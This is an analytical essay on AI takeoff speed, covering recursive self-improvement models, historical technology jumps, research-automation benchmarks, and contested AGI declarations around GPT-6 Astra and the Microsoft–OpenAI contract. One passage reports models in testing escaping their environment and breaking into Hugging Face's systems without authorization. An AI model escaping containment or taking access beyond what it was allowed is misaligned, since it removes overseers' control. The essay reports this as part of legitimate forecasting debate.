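Here I is the AI's capability and dI/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant c sets the overall pace, and a measures how strongly capability speeds up further progress. If a is 0, better AI doesn't speed up progress, so capability rises at a constant speed.

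- **a below 1:** capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- **a equal to 1:** every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- **a above 1:** each doubling takes less time than the one before, and capability becomes infinite at a finite date.

Take c = 1, a starting capability of 1 and a = 1.5. The solution is I = 1/(1 − t/2)², where t is time. Capability goes from 1 to 4 in one unit of time, from 4 to 16 in half a unit and from 16 to 64 in a quarter. Each quadrupling takes half as long as the last, and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, so infinitely many of them fit in before time 2. The table compares this with two smaller values of a:

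| Time | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

Growth can be dangerously fast even when a is exactly 1. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, introduces this idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied at that rate, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth is exponential in both cases, and only the length of a cycle differs. For AI, a cycle of rewriting software or renting more servers is short, while one that involves building a chip factory is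 long.

Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. In the "fizzle", each improvement is much harder than the last and the gains soon dwindle. In the "combustion", AI contributes to a world economy that keeps growing exponentially, at a rising rate. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. On this view, no single AI matters much compared with billions of people, so progress depends on everyone's research rather than on one system improving itself. In the "explosion", an AI reinvests its gains quickly enough to leave everyone else behind.

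His main argument for the explosion is that an AI could use its discoveries to make itself more intelligent, which people have never been able to do. Farming, science and computers all helped people to discover more, but nobody could use those discoveries to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. The argument also answers an objection in Econlib (2013) that even very intelligent people who spend their lives studying intelligence don't seem to get any smarter. They can't edit their own brains, or copy themselves and experiment on the copies.

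Econlib's other objection is that self-reinforcing processes level off in the real world. Genewein and colleagues agree that frictions usually stop this kind of growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows where AI research would level off. That level matters a great deal. If growth in the example stopped at 400, capability would never become infinite, but it would still have risen a hundredfold in the last 0.9 units of time.

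The equation has no ceiling, and it leaves out much else. It treats c as fixed, but c depends on computing power, data and money. If half of all research time is spent waiting for experiments that no amount of intelligence can shorten, even instant thinking would only double the pace. The exponent could also fall as researchers use up the easier ideas. And the equation uses a single number for capability, although an AI may be excellent at writing code and mediocre at choosing what to study.

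A fast loop could still be continuous. If time in the example is measured in years, someone extrapolating the first year's fourfold growth would expect a capability of about 14 at 1.9 years, but the actual value would be 400. By AI Impacts' formula, that is about 2.4 years ahead of the trend, far below the group's ten-year threshold. The curve would pass that threshold about four hours before it became infinite.

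### Can AI do the research?

Whether experiments slow the loop depends partly on how well AI chooses them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same one in every attempt, wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one H100, a chip for training AI, for up to 40 hours within a 120-hour limit.

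Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model under the same limits. The best human attempt at each task served as the baseline. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to match a score the expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months afterwards. This acceleration could mark the start of a fast loop, but it would look the same if developers had simply found better training methods. The faster trend is also based on less than a year of releases.

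Measured by final score instead of computing time, the models' performance relative to the experts has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant change in pace. Newer models reach good results much sooner, but their final scores are not much higher than the old trend would predict. Speed alone helps a laboratory that is short of chips, but it helps less if the next advance depends on a result that no one can reach yet.

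The models also did not invent anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 final submissions, and none contained a structural component that was absent from the published literature. A search of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs found none either. But the human experts' final submissions also had none, so this may reflect the limits of 40 hours on one chip rather than a weakness specific to AI.

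Unlike most research, the tasks also come with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts they compared the model with had been able to see their scores.

TasteVal does not measure how well models choose which problems to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer in *TASTE*, where they asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Agreement with researchers is an imperfect standard, since they may be wrong about which proposal would succeed. Still, AI seems to be further along at running a research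 project than at choosing one.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into a forecasting model by Kokotajlo and colleagues. With that trend, better research judgment alone made each doubling quicker than the last (equivalent to *a* > 1) in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as the skills they measured. They also tried an economic model of self-improvement, in which the loop sustains itself under most plausible assumptions if AI does all the research, but under far fewer if a third of research spending still goes to people.

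### The odds in November 2026

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed mainly about whether AI can set off an intelligence explosion by improving software alone, with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil put the chance of this happening over the next three years at 10 to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

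Erdil doubts that the loop would last long enough. For ten years of progress to happen in about six months, AI would have to keep getting more research out of the same chips, through many tenfold improvements, before returns ran out. He thinks the evidence is too thin to make that likely. TasteVal bears directly on this question, and its multiplier of 2.3 is a very small part of the improvement needed. Kokotajlo relies more on how close full automation of AI research seems to be. He considers it slightly more likely than not in 2027 and expects progress to accelerate a great deal afterwards, though with some uncertainty.

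Even Erdil, the sceptic in this debate, expects large changes fairly soon. His median date for full automation is 2040, but he still put AGI three decades away when Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu in April 2025. The two milestones may not be identical, but his forecast has clearly moved closer.

Christiano's view has moved further. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* had already pointed out that the continuous takeoff he expected was much faster than any mainstream view predicted. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing a government will exist within a year unless development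 slows.

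## The case for a gradual arrival

In March 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI is "not going to be an event" (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman Podcast). He said a human-level system would have to learn from video how the world works, remember large amounts, reason, and make plans that contain smaller plans. Researchers had basic techniques for many of these abilities, he said, but each would take a long time to reach human level, and making them work together was a further problem. He expected this to take "at least a decade and probably much more", partly because researchers had not yet encountered many of the problems.

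He also expected weaker systems to come first. Developers would build machines with all the components of human-level intelligence but no cleverer than a cat or a parrot, then make them smarter, adding safeguards as they went. Many groups would do this at once, so people could use well-behaved systems against one that went rogue.

LeCun claimed that AGI will come gradually and that it is far off. The second claim has held up less well. He said that language models can't really reason and certainly can't plan, but they have since solved open problems in mathematics, and METR's estimate of their time horizon had reached 12 hours by February 2026. He also argued that text holds too little information. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about a million billion bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. That argument seems more relevant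 to his physical examples, such as driving a car or filling a dishwasher, than to mathematics, which people mostly write down.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which develops "world models", systems that predict the results of an action. In 2026 his list of missing steps was much the same: an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan.

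LeCun told Fridman that the field still needed a few breakthroughs, but this could also support a sudden arrival. If the last breakthrough made all the others work, AGI might arrive soon after someone found it. LeCun assumes that each new ability will start out weak and improve slowly, and he may be right, but he gave Fridman little argument for it.

### Why a weaker version usually comes first

Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* that someone will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI itself. His argument depends on competition. The worse version would still be very valuable, so with many groups trying to build it, one of them will do so as soon as it becomes possible. He concludes that the world will have very powerful AI before it has incredibly powerful AI, and that the earlier systems will already have changed a great deal.

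Guns developed more or less gradually. The arquebus of the fifteenth century hit harder than a crossbow and took less training, but it fired more slowly and was much less accurate. Muskets and then rifles followed, and each was useful enough for armies to buy. Powered flight arrived more suddenly. Very few people were working on it around 1900, so the Wright brothers could solve several problems within a few years, before anyone else had sold a worse aeroplane. AI is much more like guns in this respect, since some of the world's largest companies are competing to build it.

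The argument is weaker if the leading companies keep their best models to themselves. The companies might still improve these models in small steps, but people outside would see only the last step.

Copying an AGI onto many machines could amplify a jump in progress that has already happened, but it is hard to see how it could cause one. Some people expect a jump because the owner of the first AGI could copy it onto a huge number of machines almost at once. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

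### How fast a "slow" takeoff would be

Under a test Christiano proposed, a takeoff is what he calls slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, output must double over eight years before it first doubles within two. The table converts these doubling times into yearly growth.

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
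|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present rate) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Suppose the world economy grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 35% in four successive years. Output is then 2.1 times its starting level, so Christiano would be right even if output doubled again the next year. If growth stayed near 3% until the year in which output doubled, he would be wrong.

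The world economy has never grown as fast as it would in this "slow" takeoff. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades, one of the fastest expansions on record, and took about seven years to double. In Christiano's scenario, the whole world would grow nearly twice as fast, and then speed up. AI Impacts compares his test with the definitions in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate by Bostrom's definitions. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

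World output is also an awkward measure of AI progress. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on the economy until it was close to transforming it. Suppose AI accounts for 0.02% of world output, and AI output grows tenfold every year while all other output grows by 3%. Total output rises by 3%, 5% and 20% in the first three years, and by 142% in the fourth. AI output follows a smooth exponential curve throughout, but this counts as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test.

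### Jumps in past technologies

Christiano's argument relies on a claim about technology in general, and AI Impacts spent several years checking how often that claim fails. Its researchers collected about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google for pictures of abrupt graphs. For some of these suggestions, they looked for historical data, chose metrics the data could support, and measured the size of any jump in years of progress at the previous rate. They left about 50 suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

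AI Impacts ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, and with 63 events that put at least one metric ten years or more ahead of its trend. Ten of these events caused robust jumps worth more than a century of progress. The other 53 were smaller or less robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, divides them into five robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years and 48 that were not robust. These are the ten large ones:

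| Event | Metric | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
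| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Until 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship, which took more than a week. The first transatlantic telegraph cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. This was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and eight years passed before another one worked.

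The 1919 flight happened differently. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, when the Wright brothers' Flyer had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. This didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic, because no aeroplane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did it, in a modified bomber, they were about four times as fast as the best liner. The record jumped in a single day, although aeroplanes had improved fairly steadily for sixteen years.

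Grace found at least one large robust jump in 32% of the trends and concluded that such jumps were more common than she had thought. AI Impacts' assessment of AGI starts from an "extremely low" base rate of jumps, but it dates from before the count was finished, when the group had verified only about five examples. The larger count makes that starting point less secure. The group also examined several arguments that AGI is a special case and found none convincing, though it considers the question open.

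The 32% can't serve as a base rate either. AI Impacts looked for jumps and describes its collection as "heavily skewed" towards them, so the figure is at best a loose upper limit for similar technologies. It could also be too low, because the researchers examined some trends over limited periods and may have missed jumps at other times.

The estimate also depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. Grace reports an average of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, and also that about 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. The leading model on Epoch AI's capability index has changed 17 times since February 2024. The chance of at least one large jump in that period would be about 0.3% at the yearly rate and about 21% at the rate per data point. Neither is a sensible forecast for AI, and the seventyfold gap between them suggests that nobody should rely heavily on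 this dataset.

Jumps tend to come with changes in the rate of progress, which may be a more useful finding. By Grace's rough count, 15 of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, record superconducting temperatures rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. If the pattern is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, rather than a return to the old trend.

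### Objections and replies

Yudkowsky doubts that smooth historical curves are very reassuring, because people often find the metric that makes progress look smooth only afterwards. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper on it, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Progress in both years would look equally steady on the right scale, but people would work out that scale only later.

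This seems to me the best objection to taking reassurance from old graphs, and it applies to jumps as well. AI Impacts measured the telegraph by how fast a 140-character message could cross the Atlantic, which nobody was tracking in 1858. Christiano's test largely avoids this problem because he named both the metric and the numbers in advance, which is a good reason to keep using it, even though output may respond late.

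Nuclear weapons are the usual counterexample to gradualism. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were then about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace lists four features that might explain the jump: physicists had only recently discovered fission, they realized late that a bomb was possible, the government then spent an enormous sum on it, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

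The first three fit AI poorly. Researchers have discussed human-level machines since the 1950s, and companies have increased their spending over many years while selling the results. The critical mass is harder to dismiss. AI that can carry on AI research without people might be a similar threshold. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether progress toward it would be smooth.

Even if AI improves smoothly, its effects might change suddenly, as transatlantic speeds did with the intercontinental missile. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to reach roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest earlier aircraft in AI Impacts' series, an airliner of 1945, reached 288 knots. The record was therefore bound to leap once rockets had the range. Grace notes that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted this, but the aircraft that held the record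 gave no warning of it.

AI might cross a threshold like this when it can do a whole job. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough for every road, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts replies that a new technology can usually help people before it replaces them. For example, a car that can't drive itself can still warn its driver about a bicycle. This argument works well for driving, but less well for tasks in which a human assistant would only slow the machine down.

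### Fast but continuous

Christiano expects takeoff to be fast and continuous. He accepts that AI will improve AI and that growth will eventually become explosive. In reply to the feedback argument, he says that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. A system that speeds up research by 10% would come before one that doubles its pace, so progress would accelerate for some time before it became explosive. He and Yudkowsky agree that progress would be very rapid once AI reached human level, but they differ mainly about how much the world will have changed by then.

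Tom Davidson takes a similar position in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. He measures takeoff from the point at which AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point at which it could automate all of them. This measure counts what AI could do, whether or not anyone has adopted it, so it avoids the delay that adoption causes in world output. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he put the chance of a takeoff lasting less than three years at about 50%, less than one year at about 25%, and ten years or more at 20%. He warned that his numbers were still changing. *AI 2027* describes a fast version of the same idea.

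People who expect a gradual takeoff have different priorities from those who expect a sudden one. Astral Codex Ten explains that a gradual takeoff would give governments some warning, and researchers could test safety methods on AI slightly below human level. But no single group would be in control, and competition between companies and states would decide much of the outcome. In a sudden takeoff, researchers would need safety methods ready beforehand, and whoever built the first system could decide how to use it. Even three years of warning would be less time than many governments take to pass and enforce a major law.

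Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a more optimistic case for gradual arrival in June 2025. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) writes that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building superintelligence. He expects people to get used to each advance and start wanting the next, as they went from being amazed that AI could write a paragraph to wondering when it would write a novel. He writes that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is "one smooth curve". LeCun would agree that there is no single day of arrival, but in March 2024 he put human-level AI at least a decade away.

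Altman's prediction that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights has held up well, given OpenAI's results in mathematics. There is much less evidence for his confidence that the change will feel "manageable", and he runs a company that benefits if people believe it. Fortune (2025) reported a heated debate on social media about his claim that takeoff had begun. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it clearly would not be.

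The essay also gives a reason to doubt its own smooth curve. Altman calls the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and suggests that it might one day fit a decade of research into a year, or even a month. That would be 10 or 120 times the present pace. On an exponential curve, people who had adapted to one doubling could expect the next to take as long. If research sped up that much, each doubling would take less time than the last, and people's success in keeping up with AI so far would be weak evidence that they could continue.

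## The case that there is no moment of arrival to find

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect AI to reach human level at some point. Other writers think nobody will find such a point, for quite different reasons. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig say that AI became general when the first large language models appeared and has only been getting better since. Yann LeCun denies that general intelligence exists, even in people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think an AI system could cross almost any threshold without much immediate effect, because a technology's effects depend on how people adopt it.

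### General but weak

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) separates how many things a system can do from how well it does them. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, and Deep Blue only played chess. Later systems handled several tasks, but only those their engineers had chosen and collected data for. A language model can attempt tasks that nobody trained it on, in most subjects and dozens of languages, working from a description or a few examples in the prompt. The models of 2023 invented court cases and failed at simple arithmetic, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered these the defects of a system that was already general.

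They compare these models to ENIAC, the American computer of 1945. It was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people could program it with loops and conditions, so it could do many kinds of calculation. They expect that decades from now people will recognise the early language models as the first AGI, much as people now recognise ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

The history of computers also shows how hard it can be to say which machine came first. In 1973 an American court found that ENIAC's designers had derived the automatic electronic digital computer from John Atanasoff, whose earlier machine could solve only systems of linear equations. ENIAC is still the first *general-purpose* electronic computer in most accounts, but only because people later decided that generality was the property that mattered.

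Agüera y Arcas and Norvig want to record general intelligence on a scorecard with many entries instead of answering yes or no. They also see a real discontinuity between narrow and general systems, which is compatible with a scorecard because a new kind of system can start with low scores. But the ability to learn from a prompt also improved from one model to the next, so even someone who accepts their whole argument can't use it to date AGI's arrival. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), similarly says that AGI is here, but "When exactly it arrived, we'll never know".

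Some philosophers take this side too. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors, who conclude that AI is already generally intelligent by reasonable standards, provided people compare it fairly with humans.

A week after the 2023 essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed it in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023) as one more breathless claim in a field with a long history of them. Marcus thinks that language models learn to produce human-sounding text without understanding it, and that AGI will need explicit machinery for handling symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already answered this kind of criticism. They reject the requirement that a system have a certain design to count as AGI, and they hold that tests will settle any claim about what language models can't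 do.

The mathematical results of 2026 support them on the second point. But they claim competence only at information tasks that people can pose in words and score with a number. That leaves out running a department or settling a family dispute, where nobody agrees on how to score the result. A system could be general in their sense and still be unable to do much of the intellectual work people do.

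### No general intelligence, even in people

LeCun's argument includes a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, the eye can send the brain 2^1,000,000 different patterns. The simplest visual skill is a rule that answers yes or no to every pattern, such as "Is this a cat?". The number of possible rules is

> 2^(2^1,000,000)

Brains can follow very few of these rules. If each of a brain's roughly 10^14 connections takes 32 bits to describe, there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains. That exponent has 16 digits, compared with more than 300,000 digits in the exponent for the number of rules. Human vision therefore covers a tiny share of the possible visual tasks, and people think of themselves as general only because they can't imagine the tasks they are unable to do.

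Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but that a brain could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

The calculation is correct, but it sets a standard of generality that nothing could meet. Nearly all of those rules are patternless lists of yeses and noes that no physical machine could store. A person and a chess program would both fail, so the standard can't be used to tell them apart. As most people use the term, AGI only requires a machine to match the range of things people do, and LeCun himself expects human-level AI eventually.

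A more modest version of the argument is stronger. Evolution gave humans a particular set of abilities, and there is no reason to expect machines to acquire them all at once or in the same order. Computers surpassed people at arithmetic in the 1940s, but filling a dishwasher, LeCun's example, is still hard for a robot. If AGI means matching the whole set, it arrives when a machine acquires the last ability, and its date depends on which abilities people include. By then the machine may be far better than people at all the others.

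### A threshold without consequences

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The wartime project had a clear endpoint, because nobody can mistake a nuclear explosion, and the bomb changed world politics almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have no such clear endpoint and no such immediate effect.

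Their first reason is that adoption is slow. Companies have to build products, retrain staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to change laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity and computers did.

They also distinguish capability (what a system can do when given a task) from power (what people allow it to do). A system might have all the knowledge of a medical researcher, but it can't do that job unless society lets it run experiments on people. So whether AI "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as OpenAI's definition requires, depends partly on laws and institutions, and nobody can establish it in a laboratory. They conclude that people could call a system AGI only after its effects were known.

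The evidence since then is mixed. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that ChatGPT has a billion users and that perhaps a third of Americans use it every week. It came out in November 2022, so it has spread far faster than electricity did. But these figures count anyone who asks it a question, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe companies changing how they work, which is much slower.

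Their distinction between capability and power has held up less well. They argued that people can choose to keep AI as a tool, whatever its abilities. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had decided to give them that access. A sufficiently capable system can sometimes take power that people meant to withhold, without waiting for customers to adopt it.

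Slow adoption also does little to restrain AI research. A laboratory can use its new model the day training ends, even if hospitals and banks are slow to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks such as computing costs and data collection to limit the resulting feedback loop, in which AI speeds up its own development, but they concede that they could be wrong and want early warning systems to detect such a loop.

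### September 2026

A few days before OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Sam Altman discussed AGI on the Sources podcast. According to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, he called it "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term". He thought declaring AGI would have no significance, and said people at OpenAI talk more about a continuous ramp towards superintelligence. But he also said AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close.

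OpenAI released Astra on Thursday 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He guessed that in a couple of years people would date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

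A reporter asked Brockman, who had already called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", whether this was a formal declaration. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials made no formal claim. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the materials also left out GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable work. The omission is odd because OpenAI's definition of AGI depends on such work.

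News coverage dropped some of the hedges. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that the company said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, and The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), left out the word "might".

In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, Brockman recalls that OpenAI's founders expected AGI to come at a point in time that everyone would agree on, and says that "it hasn't played out like that at all". Fortune (2025) reported that he had already called AGI a "continuous process" at OpenAI's developer conference that autumn. The founders had started with something like the picture in the films, and Brockman gave it up after ten years of building the technology. His change of mind is better evidence than his opinion of Astra, since admitting that the original expectation was wrong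 doesn't help to sell the model.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious. On Monday 7 September he wrote on social media that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026) reported the statement the next day in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. But Huang had already announced AGI in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. He cited the popularity of AI agents then, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Marcus recalls that in September 2023 Altman also announced, perhaps in jest, that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally, and took it back a few hours later.

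Others did not see Astra as AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if it didn't fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test on which Astra did very well, said it was not calling the model AGI. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* did call it AGI, using a definition the firm had published 13 months earlier. Setting a definition in advance is better practice than deciding after seeing the model, but the result shows only that Astra met Forrester's definition.

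### The contract that needed a date

The contractual trigger Brockman mentioned was part of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in the company since 2019. Under the original terms, Microsoft had rights only to technology that came before AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

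In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI the year before. OpenAI would have AGI only once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. An accountant could check this, but it measures commercial success rather than intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from a narrow product, or build AGI and earn very little if competitors had it too and drove down the price.

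The companies changed the procedure on 28 October 2025, in an agreement that Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI announced jointly. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's models through 2032, even if they reached AGI, but other terms still depended on the panel's verdict. According to OpenAI's version of the announcement, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. In Lockwood's summary of the terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel's verdict or 2030, whichever came first.

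Six months later they removed the trigger in an amended agreement, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April and said would bring long-term clarity. According to Microsoft's post, the revenue payments run through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to the models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and neither date depends on whether anyone has built AGI.

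Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2025 that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. That was wrong about Microsoft at the time, but the amendment made it closer to true. Microsoft and OpenAI, with billions of dollars at stake and good lawyers, tried using a profit figure and a panel of experts to determine when AGI had arrived, then settled on calendar years instead. The amendment also changed several other terms, so one side may have traded away the AGI trigger. Either way, the change shows that AGI is a poor term to base a contract on, but it doesn't establish that AGI has no moment of arrival.

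The amendment also changed who gained from a declaration of AGI. Before April 2026, a verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI had a reason to announce AGI and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. By September, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without causing a dispute over those payments. The announcement could still help OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Walsh suggests that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. Nvidia and Forrester also have commercial interests, since Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra and Forrester's post advertises a report for its clients.

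The sceptics have interests too, though smaller ones. LeCun's company is developing an alternative to language models, and Narayanan and Kapoor have written a book and a newsletter about exaggerated claims for AI. These interests don't refute anyone's argument, but they are a good reason to give announcements much less weight than results that outsiders can check.

### Vague boundaries and useful thresholds

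AGI could be real and important even if no single model turned AI into AGI. Greek philosophers knew a similar puzzle about baldness. Losing one hair never turns a man who isn't bald into a bald man, and applying that rule a hundred thousand times seems to imply that nobody is ever bald. Yet hardly anyone concludes from this that baldness doesn't exist.

Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Timothy Williamson holds that there is an exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, although nobody can know what it is. Sloan's remark about AGI fits this view. A rival account, called supervaluationism, holds that a man is definitely bald only if he counts as bald under every reasonable way of drawing the line.

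On the rival account, AGI arrives over a period rather than on a date. MYCIN meets no reasonable definition of AGI, and a machine that could do all intellectual work as well as the people who now do it would meet every one. The period between those two stages had begun by 2023 if Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition is reasonable, and it hasn't ended if Walsh is right about Astra and the eight-year-old.

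AI is a harder case than hair loss, which runs mostly in one direction along one scale. One AI system may be better at mathematics and another at running a shop, and there may be no fact about which is closer to AGI. This gives some support to the scorecard, but some comparisons are still possible, since Astra is ahead of a 2019 language model on practically everything.

We also can't infer from a vague boundary how fast AI will cross it. Nobody can say exactly when a wet street becomes a flooded one, but a burst dam can still flood a town in an hour. If AI went from helping researchers to outperforming all of them within a month, the change would be sudden even if people disagreed about which day it happened. The absence of an agreed moment is therefore weak evidence against the fast takeoff that Yudkowsky expects. Narayanan and Kapoor need their separate claim about slow adoption to argue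 against it.

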